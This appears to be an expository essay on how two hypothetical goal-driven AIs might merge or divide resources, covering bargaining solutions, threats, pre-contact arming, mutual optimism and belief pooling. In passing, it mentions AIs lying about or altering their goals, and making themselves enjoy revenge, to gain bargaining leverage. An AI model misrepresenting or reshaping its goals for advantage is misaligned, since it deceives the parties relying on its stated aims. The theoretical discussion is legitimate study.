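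Garrabrant calls this approach geometric rationality, because multiplying utilities amounts to taking their geometric average. A successor that followed the rule would prefer Dai's coin toss to either certain outcome, because the toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and each certain outcome scores 0. The next table compares three equally weighted successors whose parents have linear utility.

| What the successor maximizes | 100 units of uniform matter | Expected output for each parent in the unexplored region |
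|---|---|---|
| Sum of the parents' expected utilities | Indifferent between all splits | 150 |
| Expected sum of the logarithms | 50-50 split | 100 |
| Product of the parents' expected utilities | 50-50 split or a fair lottery | 150, if it keeps to its plan |

The condition in the last row is important. Once the successor learns that the region suits paperclips, it plans to make 300 paperclips and no thumbtacks. If it applied its rule again at that point, this plan would score 300 × 0 = 0, while making 150 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks would score 7,500. It would want to switch to the second plan, and if it were free to do so, both parents would have expected less from the start.

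Ihor (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, says that it is rational to stick to a plan that no longer looks best. The usual defense of the independence axiom is that someone can exploit any agent who violates it, by charging the agent a little to adopt a plan and then a little more to abandon it. Ihor builds on a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, who showed that an agent must satisfy the axiom if it carries out the plans it makes and its choice at each moment depends only on what can still happen. An agent that has only the first property can violate the axiom without paying anyone, because it declines every offer to abandon its plan. Garrabrant's couple, for example, would refuse to pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston.

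Ihor also quotes Garrabrant's remark that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". The standard theory assumes that an agent stops caring about how things might have gone once it learns how they went. Garrabrant thinks rationality doesn't require this.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied with a dilemma from Johan Gustafsson's work. Someone who sticks to such a plan must either act against their own preferences when the time comes, which seems irrational, or change those preferences to fit the plan, which is no defense of the original ones. Thornley also corrected a claim that agents can protect themselves by predicting their own future changes of mind. Such agents may still pay for something they could have had for free, and Ihor amended the post to say so.

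Gustafsson's dilemma seems much less serious for a successor than for a person. The successor has no earlier preferences to go against, and the two AIs can build it to want to carry out the plan. Some of Ihor's readers would say that it then satisfies the axiom, with a utility function over whole plans instead of final quantities of paperclips. Ihor objects that if outcomes can be redescribed this freely, no behavior could count as a violation. The disagreement matters little to two AIs designing a successor. Any plan that maximizes the product is Pareto-optimal, so if they can list the possible plans in advance, they can also reach it with Slepnev's recipe.

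People who expect advanced AIs to obey the axiom often appeal to these arguments about exploitation. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the arguments depend on substantive assumptions, unlike a theorem such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It also distinguishes the claim that rational agents ought to satisfy an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced AIs will. One of Ihor's readers asked whether AIs that follow the axiom would at least gain more resources over time in a free market. Another answered that it depends on what you measure, since AIs that maximize expected resources will naturally have the most if you measure the expected amount.

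In *Geometric UDT*, Abram Demski (2025) tries to get the fairness of Garrabrant's approach without giving up the axiom. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, Dai's proposal that an agent should choose a complete policy in advance instead of deciding after each observation. Demski considers one AI that doesn't know whether humans value puppies or rainbows, and thinks each equally likely. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Suppose that, whichever they value, they care as much about the world that might have been as about the real one. Making whatever humans turn out to value then has an expected value of 95, but always making rainbows has one of 100, so the AI would fill the universe with rainbows even after learning that humans love puppies.

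This is the flat frontier again, with two hypotheses in place of two AIs. Demski's solution is to treat the hypotheses as bargainers. Each hypothesis's default is what it would get from an AI that updates on evidence in the normal way. The AI chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the gains over these defaults. The result is Pareto-optimal, so it maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities, though not the ones the AI started with.

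That guarantee is weak when the frontier is flat. In the puppy example, the probabilities that support the fair policy are about 53% for puppies and 47% for rainbows. At those probabilities, always making puppies, always making rainbows and making whatever humans value all have an expected value of about 94.7. An AI that knew only the new probabilities would be indifferent between them, so it would also have to remember which policy the bargain selected. Another weakness, which Demski mentions, is that if two hypotheses have exactly opposite utility functions, no policy benefits both, so the product of gains can't rise above zero even when every other hypothesis could gain.

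A commenter told Demski that always making rainbows was the right answer, because rainbows take fewer resources to make and under either hypothesis it doesn't matter which world they are in. This reply is harder to make to the thumbtack AI, which, unlike a hypothesis, exists and can refuse to merge.

### Coalitions that keep their members distinct

All these repairs assume that the parents can foresee the successor's choices well enough to bargain over them. In 2025 Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that they usually can't, and that they therefore have a reason not to merge into a single maximizer. Two people whose utility is linear in cake face the same three options as the AIs with uniform matter: all the cake for one, all for the other, or indifference. They might want their successor to value fairness between them, but a weighted average of their utilities can't include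 a value that neither of them had. After the merger, nothing protects either person's interests in situations they didn't consider.

Ngo prefers what he calls coalitional agency. The merged agent remains a coalition whose members keep their own goals and make decisions by a procedure that each member does best by following honestly. In the most familiar example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Ngo also suggests auctions for choosing actions, prediction markets for forming beliefs and voting for comparing values. The members would bargain over which procedure to use rather than over outcomes, because a procedure can also deal with problems that nobody anticipated.

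Cake-cutting works surprisingly well for the matter in two halves. Each unit in the first half makes 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, and each unit in the second half makes 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI cuts and knows what the thumbtack AI wants, it can put all 50 units of the first half and 12.5 units of the second in one pile, and the remaining 37.5 units in the other. Either pile would make 75 thumbtacks, so the thumbtack AI will choose the smaller one if the paperclip AI adds a tiny amount to it. The paperclip AI makes 112.5 paperclips from the rest. This is the same Pareto-optimal deal that took a lottery over two successors to reach, and neither AI has given up its goals.

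The procedure does worse in the unexplored region. If the AIs explore first and cut afterwards, each gets half the region and can expect 100 instead of 150. They could avoid the loss by applying a procedure to plans before they explore, but then they would be bargaining in advance again.

Readers of *A fungibility theorem* had argued over the same trade-off years earlier. One pointed out that a bargaining rule can always select Pareto-optimal outcomes without maximizing any single weighted sum, because the weights that match its choices may change with the options available. For example, suppose the rule maximizes the product of paperclips and thumbtacks. With 100 units of resources that can each make 1 paperclip or 1 thumbtack, it selects 50 of each, which requires equal weights. If each unit can instead make 3 paperclips or 1 thumbtack, it selects 150 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks, which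 requires a thumbtack to count three times as much as a paperclip. The reply was that the AIs should choose one policy for all the options they might face, weighted by how likely they are. A single set of weights can then support the whole policy. The unexplored region shows how much the AIs can gain this way, but they need to know roughly which options might come up, and Ngo doubts that they would.

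Ngo's critics mostly defended the weighted sum. One said that the cake example failed to take linear utility seriously. This critic argued that both sides should accept a successor that gives all the cake to whichever side takes fewer resources to serve. If each side is equally likely to be that one, both are offered slightly more than twice as much cake half the time. Ngo agreed, but said that the approach fails once the bargaining is even slightly less ideal. Another critic expected realistic AIs to have more complicated preferences than a desire for one cake, and therefore a curved frontier, where a weighted sum works without a coin toss.

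Sudhir objected that Ngo had confused outcomes with mechanisms. A weighted sum describes the outcome a group reaches, and the group need not reach it by asking members to report their utilities and adding up the answers. A market with perfect competition, full information and no transaction costs leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome, so it maximizes some weighted sum even though every trader pursues their own interests. Sudhir would therefore treat friction between members as a measure of how far a coalition falls short of being one agent. He also thought that defining coalitions by honest procedures adds very little, because any procedure is equivalent to an honest one if you count the members' own strategies as part of it.

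Sudhir's distinction is sound, but it doesn't resolve Ngo's practical worry about which mergers the members could actually carry out. He compared the problem to a marriage in which each spouse makes some of the decisions. They may act inconsistently if they can't consult each other, and one spouse could in principle do better by making every decision with both people's interests in mind. But the other would be foolish to hand over that much power. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for a similar reason.

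One answer is joint construction, which gives the power to a new agent instead of to either parent. Ngo accepted that this could work if the parents' code contains explicit utility functions that someone can add together. If the parents are neural networks that nobody can interpret, there is nothing to add. (He also worried that an AI might lie about its goals, or even change them, to get a better deal.)

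In Ngo's view, how easily an AI can merge depends more on whether others can read its goals than on whether it maximizes expected utility. Companies can merge fairly easily partly because they nearly have a simple stated goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages could join whole countries, as in the unification of Spain, because the rulers' interests represented the much messier interests of the population. A reader of Ngo's post feared that AIs and humans would face pressure to simplify their goals to join a winning coalition, before they understood what those goals should be. Ngo was more hopeful, since few agents want their goals simplified and they would all have a reason to cooperate to resist the pressure.

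## How would relative power set each side's weight?

Whatever form the successor takes, the two AIs have to agree on how much each of them will get. In most descriptions of a merger, this depends on their relative power, but the AIs still have to fix a scale for each utility function and decide what counts as power. The paperclip AI might have a 60% chance of winning a war but hold only half of the matter at stake. The thumbtack AI would probably lose, but it might be able to destroy nearly everything in the process. The thumbtack AI is weaker if power means the odds of victory, equal if it means resources, and might even be stronger if it means the ability to do damage.

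Economists have proposed several rules for bargains of this kind. Most start from what each side would get without a deal, then set the weights to fit the deal.

### Sharing what peace saves

The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets each side's utility at zero if they don't cooperate, so that only gains over this disagreement point count. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. With 100 units of uniform matter, war is worth 48 units to the paperclip AI and 32 to the thumbtack AI, and peace saves the other 20. The product is largest when each side gains 10 of those units, so the paperclip AI gets 58 units and the thumbtack AI 42.

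This rule doesn't require a common scale for the two AIs' utilities. If we multiply all the thumbtack AI's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger, so the same deal still has the largest product.

Multiplying utilities may seem arbitrary, but Nash derived the rule from a few conditions. The deal should be Pareto-optimal, and if the two sides' positions are identical, they should gain equally. Taking away options that the two sides wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change their choice. The proof is short:

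1. Rescale the utilities so that the deal with the highest product gives each side a gain of exactly 1.
2. No other deal can now offer gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that mixed a little of it with the first deal would have a higher product than the first deal.
3. Add imaginary options until the set is symmetrical, without letting any pair of gains add up to more than 2. The first two conditions now pick the deal in which each side gains 1.
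4. Take the imaginary options away again. By the third condition the answer stays the same.

The proof also gives the weights. Nash's deal maximizes the plain sum of the rescaled utilities, so each side's weight on the original scale is proportional to 1 divided by its gain. In the 100-unit example, both sides gain 10, so their weights are equal. The paperclip AI's greater strength doesn't affect the weights, only which of the many tied splits the AIs choose, or the odds if they draw lots.

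Equal gains are specific to this example. In Nash's own illustration, Bill and Jack barter small items such as a book, a ball and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5, but Bill didn't necessarily get the better bargain, because the utility scales are arbitrary. If they could also pay each other in money, and each valued it linearly, they would make the same money profit. For the two AIs, uniform matter serves the same purpose as money.

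A split by odds of victory would give them 60 and 40 units instead. The paperclip AI then gets 12 of the 20 units that peace saves. The difference from Nash's solution is small here, but it grows as war becomes more destructive. If war destroyed 70 units, the AIs could expect only 18 and 12 from fighting, and Nash's solution would be 53 and 47. If war destroyed everything, Nash's solution would be an even split, however good the paperclip AI's chances of winning were. This seems reasonable, since the winner would get nothing.

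### When the possible deals are lopsided

The rules' results differ more when matter is not uniform. In the earlier case, half the matter is twice as good for paperclips and the other half is twice as good for thumbtacks. If a war destroys a fifth of each half, the winner can make 120 of its product instead of 150, so war is worth 72 paperclips to one AI and 48 thumbtacks to the other. Nash's solution is to make 100 of each.

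The paperclip AI might object that this ignores its best options. It could get as many as 126 paperclips, a gain of 54, without leaving the thumbtack AI worse off than war would. The thumbtack AI could get at most 114 thumbtacks on the same terms, a gain of 66. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used different conditions, under which such options do matter. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Here that fraction is about 62%, or 105.5 paperclips and 89 thumbtacks in total.

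Suppose the AIs could no longer produce more than 100 paperclips. Nash's solution would stay the same, because it didn't use the lost options. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would drop to about 95 paperclips and 102 thumbtacks. Neither response is clearly a mistake. The lost options could still matter, because a side can benefit from having an extreme option to give up in bargaining even if it never expected to get it.

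| Rule | Uniform matter (paperclips, thumbtacks) | Matter in two halves (paperclips, thumbtacks) |
|---|---|---|
| No deal (war) | 48, 32 | 72, 48 |
| Nash | 58, 42 | 100, 100 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 58, 42 | 105.5, 89 |
| Output in proportion to odds of victory | 60, 40 | 112.5, 75 |

In the right-hand column, the last two deals have the same weights, 2/3 for paperclips and 1/3 for thumbtacks, because both lie on the same straight segment of the frontier. They differ only in the lottery needed to reach them. Each lottery is between an equally weighted successor and an all-paperclip successor, and the all-paperclip successor has an 11% chance in one and a 25% chance in the other. So even after the AIs have fixed their scales, the weights don't determine how well each side does.

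### The slug and the galaxy

Stuart Armstrong tried to make the scaling of each side's utility function reflect that side's power. He had taken part in a project at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to find a single correct way of merging utility functions, and reported that it had mostly shown how hard this was. Of the methods its members tried, scaling each side's utility from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best had the most good properties, but Armstrong called it very silly. The project had not come close to dealing with differences in power.

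In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong (2013) imagines a meeting between the New Republic, which controls a galaxy, and a slug that may or may not own one leaf. If both have utilities between 0 and 1, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production will go to satisfying the slug, and the Republic would never agree to this.

Armstrong's Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution starts from the idea that what you offer someone in a trade is influence over your decisions. Each side therefore sets its utility at 0 if they make no deal and at 1 if it controls all of the other side's decisions. The successor then maximizes the sum of the two utilities. Controlling the slug would gain the Republic only one leaf, so that leaf counts for as much in the sum as everything the slug would gain from controlling the galaxy, and the Republic's wishes dominate almost completely.

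For two AIs with linear utility and uniform matter, his rule weights each side by the resources it holds. If the paperclip AI holds 60 units and the thumbtack AI holds 40, the paperclip AI could gain 40 units by controlling the other, so each unit counts as 1/40 to it. The thumbtack AI could gain 60, so each unit counts as 1/60 to it, and the weights are in the ratio 60 to 40. But a successor with those weights would make only paperclips, because maximizing an unequal weighted sum on a flat frontier gives everything to the side with the larger weight.

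Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments. If Alice and Carol both have linear utility, whoever owns slightly more gets everything. Another commenter noticed a perverse consequence. If Alice is slightly ahead, she should refuse a gift that would benefit her but benefit Carol enough to overtake her, because Alice would then lose everything.

Armstrong agreed that the rule works this way but defended it. He argued that a side that doesn't know whom it will meet is about as likely to get the better end of a lopsided deal as the worse end. The Mutual Worth deal has the highest total on his scale, so on average the side does at least as well as under a rule that guarantees equal gains. A commenter replied that this depends on whom the side expects to meet. If Alice has an even chance of meeting Carol, who owns slightly more than she does, or Dave, who owns almost nothing, then half the time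 she loses everything and half the time she gains almost nothing. Armstrong accepted that Alice would then prefer Nash's solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky one, and said he had been assuming the greatest possible ignorance.

That assumption is a poor fit for two AIs at a border. By the time they negotiate, each has some idea of what the other holds, and neither can count on later meetings to make up for losing everything in this one.

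Dai's other counterexample concerns a side whose wants are quickly satisfied. Alice and Bob each own one unit of resources, and Alice's utility is linear. Bob values his first unit as much as Alice values hers, but he values further resources only a ninth as much, and anything beyond 1.9 units not at all. Controlling Alice would therefore raise Bob's utility by only 0.1, so the rule multiplies his utility by ten. Between 1 and 1.9 units, Bob's resources now count for 10/9 per unit, while Alice's count for 1. Bob therefore ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units, although he values the last 0.9 far less than his first unit.

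Nash's solution would leave them with one unit each, because any transfer would make someone worse off than the default. In other cases it works against the side that is easier to satisfy. Suppose the thumbtack AI's utility is the square root of the units it gets, while the paperclip AI's stays linear. The thumbtack AI now values the gamble of war the same as a guaranteed 12.8 units, and Nash's solution gives it about 30.5 units instead of 42. An AI that wants the largest possible share would therefore want to appear easy to satisfy under Armstrong's rule but hard to satisfy under Nash's.

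Armstrong suggested that anyone worried about losses could restrict the rule to deals that leave nobody worse off than the default. If the default is war over the 100 units, the thumbtack AI then gets its 32 units and the paperclip AI gets everything saved by avoiding war. This deal is barely acceptable, since the thumbtack AI gains nothing from peace. As a commenter told him, the reliable way to ensure that nobody loses is to choose the deal first and work backwards to the weights.

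### Paying for the power to destroy

Nash's 1950 paper assumes that neither side can affect the other's well-being without its consent, which is untrue of two AIs that could go to war. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to include threats, with each side choosing what it will do if they don't reach a deal. Each side then has a reason to choose something that would hurt the other, because this improves its bargaining position.

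Suppose the thumbtack AI builds a device that lets it destroy half of the remaining 80 units if it loses the war. Its chance of winning is still 40%, so war is worth 32 units to it, as before. But war is now worth only 0.6 × 40 = 24 units to the paperclip AI. Peace saves 44 units, and Nash's solution gives the paperclip AI 46 and the thumbtack AI 54, even though the thumbtack AI would probably lose the war. A split by odds of victory would still be 60-40, since the device doesn't affect who wins.

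The device earned the thumbtack AI 12 units, half the harm it threatened. Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, makes the same point about a closely related rule for people who can pay each other. If you become able to do something that you don't care about but your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not doing it. Everyone therefore has a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting everyone else, even if nobody ever uses them.

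### Arming before contact

An AI also gains by building weapons that improve its chance of winning. Suppose each AI can turn 5 units of matter into weapons before they meet, raising its chance of winning by ten percentage points. If both do this, the odds stay at 60-40. War would still destroy 20 units, and the AIs settle by Nash's solution after choosing whether to arm. The table gives the paperclip AI's share first.

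| | Thumbtack AI unarmed | Thumbtack AI armed |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip AI unarmed** | 58, 42 | 47.5, 47.5 |
| **Paperclip AI armed** | 62.5, 32.5 | 52, 38 |

Each AI does better by arming, whatever the other does. When both arm, they end up with 52 and 38 units, though they could have had 58 and 42.

In this example, an AI gains as much from building such weapons when it expects a war as when it expects a merger, because every number in the table is exactly 10 higher than what the same AI would get from fighting. (If the AIs planned to split by odds of victory, each would gain more from arming than it would in a war.) However, the device that destroys matter after a defeat adds 12 units to what the thumbtack AI can expect from a bargain and nothing to what it can expect from a war. An AI that expects to merge therefore has a reason to build some weapons that an AI expecting to fight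 wouldn't build.

People who expect AIs to merge reply that the AIs don't have to build the weapons, because both can predict how much an arms race would use up and how it would end, and include this in the bargain. In the example, an arms race would leave them with 52 and 38 units. Skipping it saves 10 units, and dividing the saving equally gives them 57 and 43. The threat of an arms race still shifts one unit to the thumbtack AI, but neither AI wastes anything.

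This reply seems right about arms races that begin after the two AIs make contact, but it doesn't work for weapons they build earlier. An AI can't negotiate with a rival it hasn't found, and by the time they meet, the matter it used for weapons is gone. It might still not arm in advance if it thinks a meeting is unlikely, or if it can build weapons quickly enough once it sees a rival coming.

The choice of bargaining rule could reduce the waste. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two sides who split their labour between making guns and producing goods, then share disputed land, knowing they could fight over it instead. It compares the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with two other rules. One gives both sides the same gain over war. The other, called equal sacrifice, has both sides give up the same amount from the best deal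 each could hope for.

If the two sides are identical, each gets half of the land under any of the three rules, so the rules differ only in how much the sides waste on guns. They arm most under equal gains, less under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and least under equal sacrifice. They arm less when the outcome depends less directly on what each side would get from fighting. Anbarci and his co-authors argue that diplomatic norms against making threats may therefore be valuable, even among countries that all keep armies. If the sides are very different, they may not both prefer the same rule.

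Their result relies on diminishing returns to land, so it doesn't help our two AIs much. With uniform matter and linear utility, the most the AIs can hope to get is 68 and 52 units respectively. If each gives up 10, they get 58 and 42, the same as under the other two rules. They would arm just as heavily whichever of the three rules they expected.

Large gains from trade might do more to discourage arming. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, which builds on this model, finds that when the gains from trade are large, at least one of the equal-gain and equal-sacrifice rules can support peace with no arming. Nash's solution always leads to some arming, and when the gains are small, all the rules do. Two AIs that want different products from the same kind of matter have little to trade, so they seem to be close to the case where every rule leads to arming.

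### Rules that give threats less influence

Another approach is to ignore threats that a side wouldn't want to carry out. Diffractor suggests that the disagreement point should consist of actions that are each side's best response to the other's, rather than actions it chose only because the other side hates them. Neither AI would then regret its plan if negotiations failed. The AIs would divide the gains from that point equally.

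This rules out threats that would leave an AI worse off if it carried them out, but it is less clear whether it rules out the thumbtack AI's device. After losing a war, the thumbtack AI gets nothing whether or not it destroys the remaining matter, so both choices are best responses. There are therefore at least two possible disagreement points, and they lead to very different bargains. Diffractor lists this as one of the proposal's main problems, since there are usually many such points and no obvious way to choose between them. A reader also objected that AIs would have an extra reason to change their own preferences before bargaining. For example, an AI that made itself enjoy revenge would then have a reason to carry out its threats.

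A later post in the same series proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. In the two-player version, the players can pay each other, and a random draw decides who has the initiative. That player chooses its action and pays the other just enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The other then gets whatever further gain the two can make by cooperating fully. Each side's ROSE value is its average result over both orders.

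Some threats don't work under this rule. Suppose the second AI, which lacks the initiative, can get 50 units by going its own way, and the two can make 100 together. The first AI gives the second 50 and keeps 50. Now suppose the first AI has a weapon that destroys 30 of the second's units whatever the second does. The second would get only 20 by going its own way, but the two can make only 70 together, so the first AI gives the second 20 and still keeps 50.

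The rule gives less protection against a weapon that the first AI fires only if the other refuses to cooperate. The two can still make 100 together, but the first AI now pays 20 and keeps 80. The post acknowledges that the rule resists threats but is not immune to them. Threats can gain only so much, because no player's ROSE value can exceed the best result that player could have reached without payments. If both sides had perfect weapons of this kind, the result would be roughly as good for each as a fair coin toss for everything. A war that starts only if negotiations fail is also a threat of this kind, so the ROSE value would probably not stop two AIs from arming before they met.

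### What the rules leave open

None of these rules determines which rule the AIs should use. With the matter split in half, the paperclip AI would want output to follow the odds of victory, and the thumbtack AI would want Nash's solution. Asking which rule would survive as a social norm doesn't help much either. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studied which outcomes are easiest for a society to sustain when its members can break the norm at a cost. Depending on the assumptions about technology, the answer may be Nash's solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of money.

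The AIs could bargain over which rule to use, but they would then need a way to settle that bargain. This problem may be minor. With uniform matter, the rules differ by only 2 units, while a war would destroy 20, so both AIs would be foolish to let negotiations fail over the choice of rule.

The choice of disagreement point can matter much more than the choice between Nash's solution and a split by odds of victory. The thumbtack AI's device moved 12 units, six times the difference between those two. Armstrong thought that the default distinguishes a threat from an offer, because a threat makes the default worse and an offer improves on it. But he assumed that a default exists. The default could be the situation at first contact, the situation before either AI started building weapons, or the war they would actually fight. Each choice favours a different side, and it may be hard to tell whether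 an AI built a weapon to extract concessions or to defend itself.

The split also depends on who counts as one bargainer. Suppose a newcomer meets two other AIs, and peace among all three would save 30 units. Nash's solution gives each AI 10 if they bargain as three parties, but gives the newcomer 15 if the other two have already merged and so count as one party. Armstrong thought the most important next step was to find out whether the order in which AIs meet affects the result, and he hoped for a rule that would still work when many AIs meet in an unpredictable order.

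## What if they disagree about the facts, including who would win?

In the examples so far, both AIs put the paperclip AI's chance of winning a war at 60%. Suppose instead that the paperclip AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and the thumbtack AI thinks it has a 60% chance. War still destroys 20 of the 100 units, so the paperclip AI expects 0.8 × 80 = 64 units from fighting, and the thumbtack AI expects 0.6 × 80 = 48. Each wants at least that much from a deal, which adds up to 112 units, so no split of the 100 satisfies both.

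Optimism doesn't always rule out a deal, and it is less of an obstacle the more a war would destroy. If a war would leave 80 of 100 units, the AIs can still find a split as long as the chances they give themselves add up to less than 1.25. If war destroyed 70 units, two AIs that put their chances of winning at 80% and 60% would expect only 24 and 18 units from fighting, and many splits would suit both. If war would destroy more than half of everything, even two AIs that are both certain of winning can find a split they prefer to fighting.

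### Can two rational AIs both expect to win?

The true chances add up to 1, so at least one of the two optimists is wrong. Fearon considers three reasons the leaders of two states might both be optimistic: emotion may bias their judgment, they may analyze a complicated world differently, or each may know something the other doesn't. He counts only the third as fully rational, following Harsanyi, who argued that rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities.

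Private information may not be enough either, because each side can learn from the other's willingness to fight. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates this with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then bet on who has the higher number, but only if both agree, and each pays a small fee to bet. Against a random roll, a 4 is more likely to win than lose. But if Bob bets only with a 4 or more, Alice can't beat him with a 4, so she should wait for a 5. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 is too low as well. If both wait for a 6, they can only tie and lose the fee, so they never bet. Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism can't cause a war that happens only if both sides choose it.

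Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that this argument lets either side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In their model, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing how strong the other is. Suppose the thumbtack AI would win a war with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and only the thumbtack AI knows which. It will accept 32 units if weak but needs 56 if strong. The paperclip AI can offer 56 and be sure of keeping 44, or it can offer 32. The lower offer leaves it with 68 if the thumbtack AI is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 to it if the thumbtack AI is strong.

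If the paperclip AI thinks there is a 25% chance that its opponent is strong, the low offer is worth 0.75 × 68 + 0.25 × 24 = 57 units. It will make the low offer and accept a 25% risk of war. It would do the same if it thought the chance of a strong opponent was anything below about 55%. If the thumbtack AI refuses, the paperclip AI learns that its opponent is strong and would like to offer more. But if refusing reliably led to a better offer, a weak thumbtack AI would refuse too.

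This model seems closer to a first meeting between two AIs than the dice game does, because neither AI can make the other accept a border.

### Why a strong AI can't just say so

A strong thumbtack AI could announce its strength, but a weak one would make the same announcement, so the paperclip AI has no reason to believe it. Fearon's example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Actions such as mobilizing troops are more convincing because a weak state would hesitate to take them, but they convince partly by creating a real risk of war.

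States also have reasons to hide their strength, since an enemy that knows their plans can prepare for them. Fearon suggests that such secrecy helps explain the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even.

AIs might be able to let each other inspect their forces. If nobody can fake an inspection, the strongest AIs will invite one, and any that refuse will look weaker. The next strongest then have a reason to invite one too, and so on, until refusing amounts to admitting weakness. Economists call this unraveling.

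Inspection can fail to settle a disagreement about who would win if it would reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a strong army and a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors assessing the army would also find the weak point, which their own country could then attack. So the strong country refuses inspection, and if its rival thinks the army is probably weak, they go to war.

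DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a program that can read the other side's program before deciding what to reveal. It reveals everything if the other program is committed to the agreed terms, including not attacking the weak point. Otherwise it reveals nothing and takes whatever action would hurt the other side most. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the sides can then reach any possible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could get while the other was punishing it, including outcomes that waste nothing. But each side has to be sure that the program it reads is the one the other will run.

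Inventors have a similar problem, because a buyer who has seen an idea can use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents for both sides negotiate inside secure hardware that releases the secret and the payment together or not at all. Real hardware of this kind is not perfectly secure, so the proposal relies on several independent providers. As *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains, breaking into one of them then doesn't expose the secret. Two AIs meeting between galaxies would have no independent providers.

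Joint construction might solve the problem more simply. The parents could agree on a rule instead of a split. After they have shut down, the successor examines everything they knew, estimates each side's chance of winning, and gives each side what it could have expected from war plus half of the 20 units that peace saves. The paperclip AI, which thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, expects 64 + 10 = 74 units from this rule. The thumbtack AI, which thinks its own chance is 60%, expects 48 + 10 = 58. Both accept, although their expectations add up to 132 units and there are only 100 to divide. If the successor concludes that the paperclip AI had a 65% chance, the shares are 62 and 38. Both shares are smaller than the parents expected, but the parents have already shut down, so neither can object or exploit the other's weak points.

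### Averaging two confident beliefs

This rule works only if both parents trust the successor's estimate. They may not, because AIs from different civilizations may start from different priors and draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Experience should bring their estimates closer on questions they can test repeatedly, but it helps much less in predicting the outcome of a war that can happen only once.

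In a 2008 example from Dai, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. They can try to open it the next day, at a cost of $1 for each combination they try. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because their priors differ.

If the AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge into an AI that averages their priors, the merged AI gives each combination a 45% chance. A guess is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, less than the 2 it could get by spending the dollar on something else, so it tries neither combination. Because the original AIs can foresee this, they refuse to merge.

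The parent AIs decide whether to merge, and each expects a loss from merging. An outsider who trusted both AIs equally might still say that the merged AI is right to save its money, since two different combinations can't both be 90% likely.

Logarithmic pooling is an alternative to averaging beliefs. It raises each agent's probabilities to a power that reflects that agent's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) compare the two methods in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes and assume that it prefers the outcomes it considers likely, with each outcome's utility equal to the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it.

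For example, suppose the possible outcomes are a compromise, all paperclips and all thumbtacks. One agent gives them probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and the other gives them 80%, 1% and 19%. With equal weights, the two methods produce these results:

| | Compromise | All paperclips | All thumbtacks | Expected utility for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 80% | 19% or 1% | 1% or 19% | −0.54 |
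| Average | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |
| Logarithmic pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.51 |

Both agents do better in the logarithmic pool than alone, because the pool moves probability toward the outcome they both like. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling has the same limit when there are only two outcomes, but with three or more it sometimes benefits everyone. For some groups, though, no set of weights does.

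The model describes parts of a single neural network. It fits two AIs in space less well, because an AI that wants paperclips can expect thumbtacks without wanting them.

Logarithmic pooling also makes the problem of the safe worse. Suppose each AI thinks the other's combination has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The pooled probability of each combination is then about 8%, so the merged AI is even less willing to try one. The two AIs need a way to merge without giving up their separate beliefs.

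### Betting on a cake

Critch and Russell found the general form of such a merger. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

An even split gives each of them 20. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. This is in effect a bet that both expect to win, so each now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

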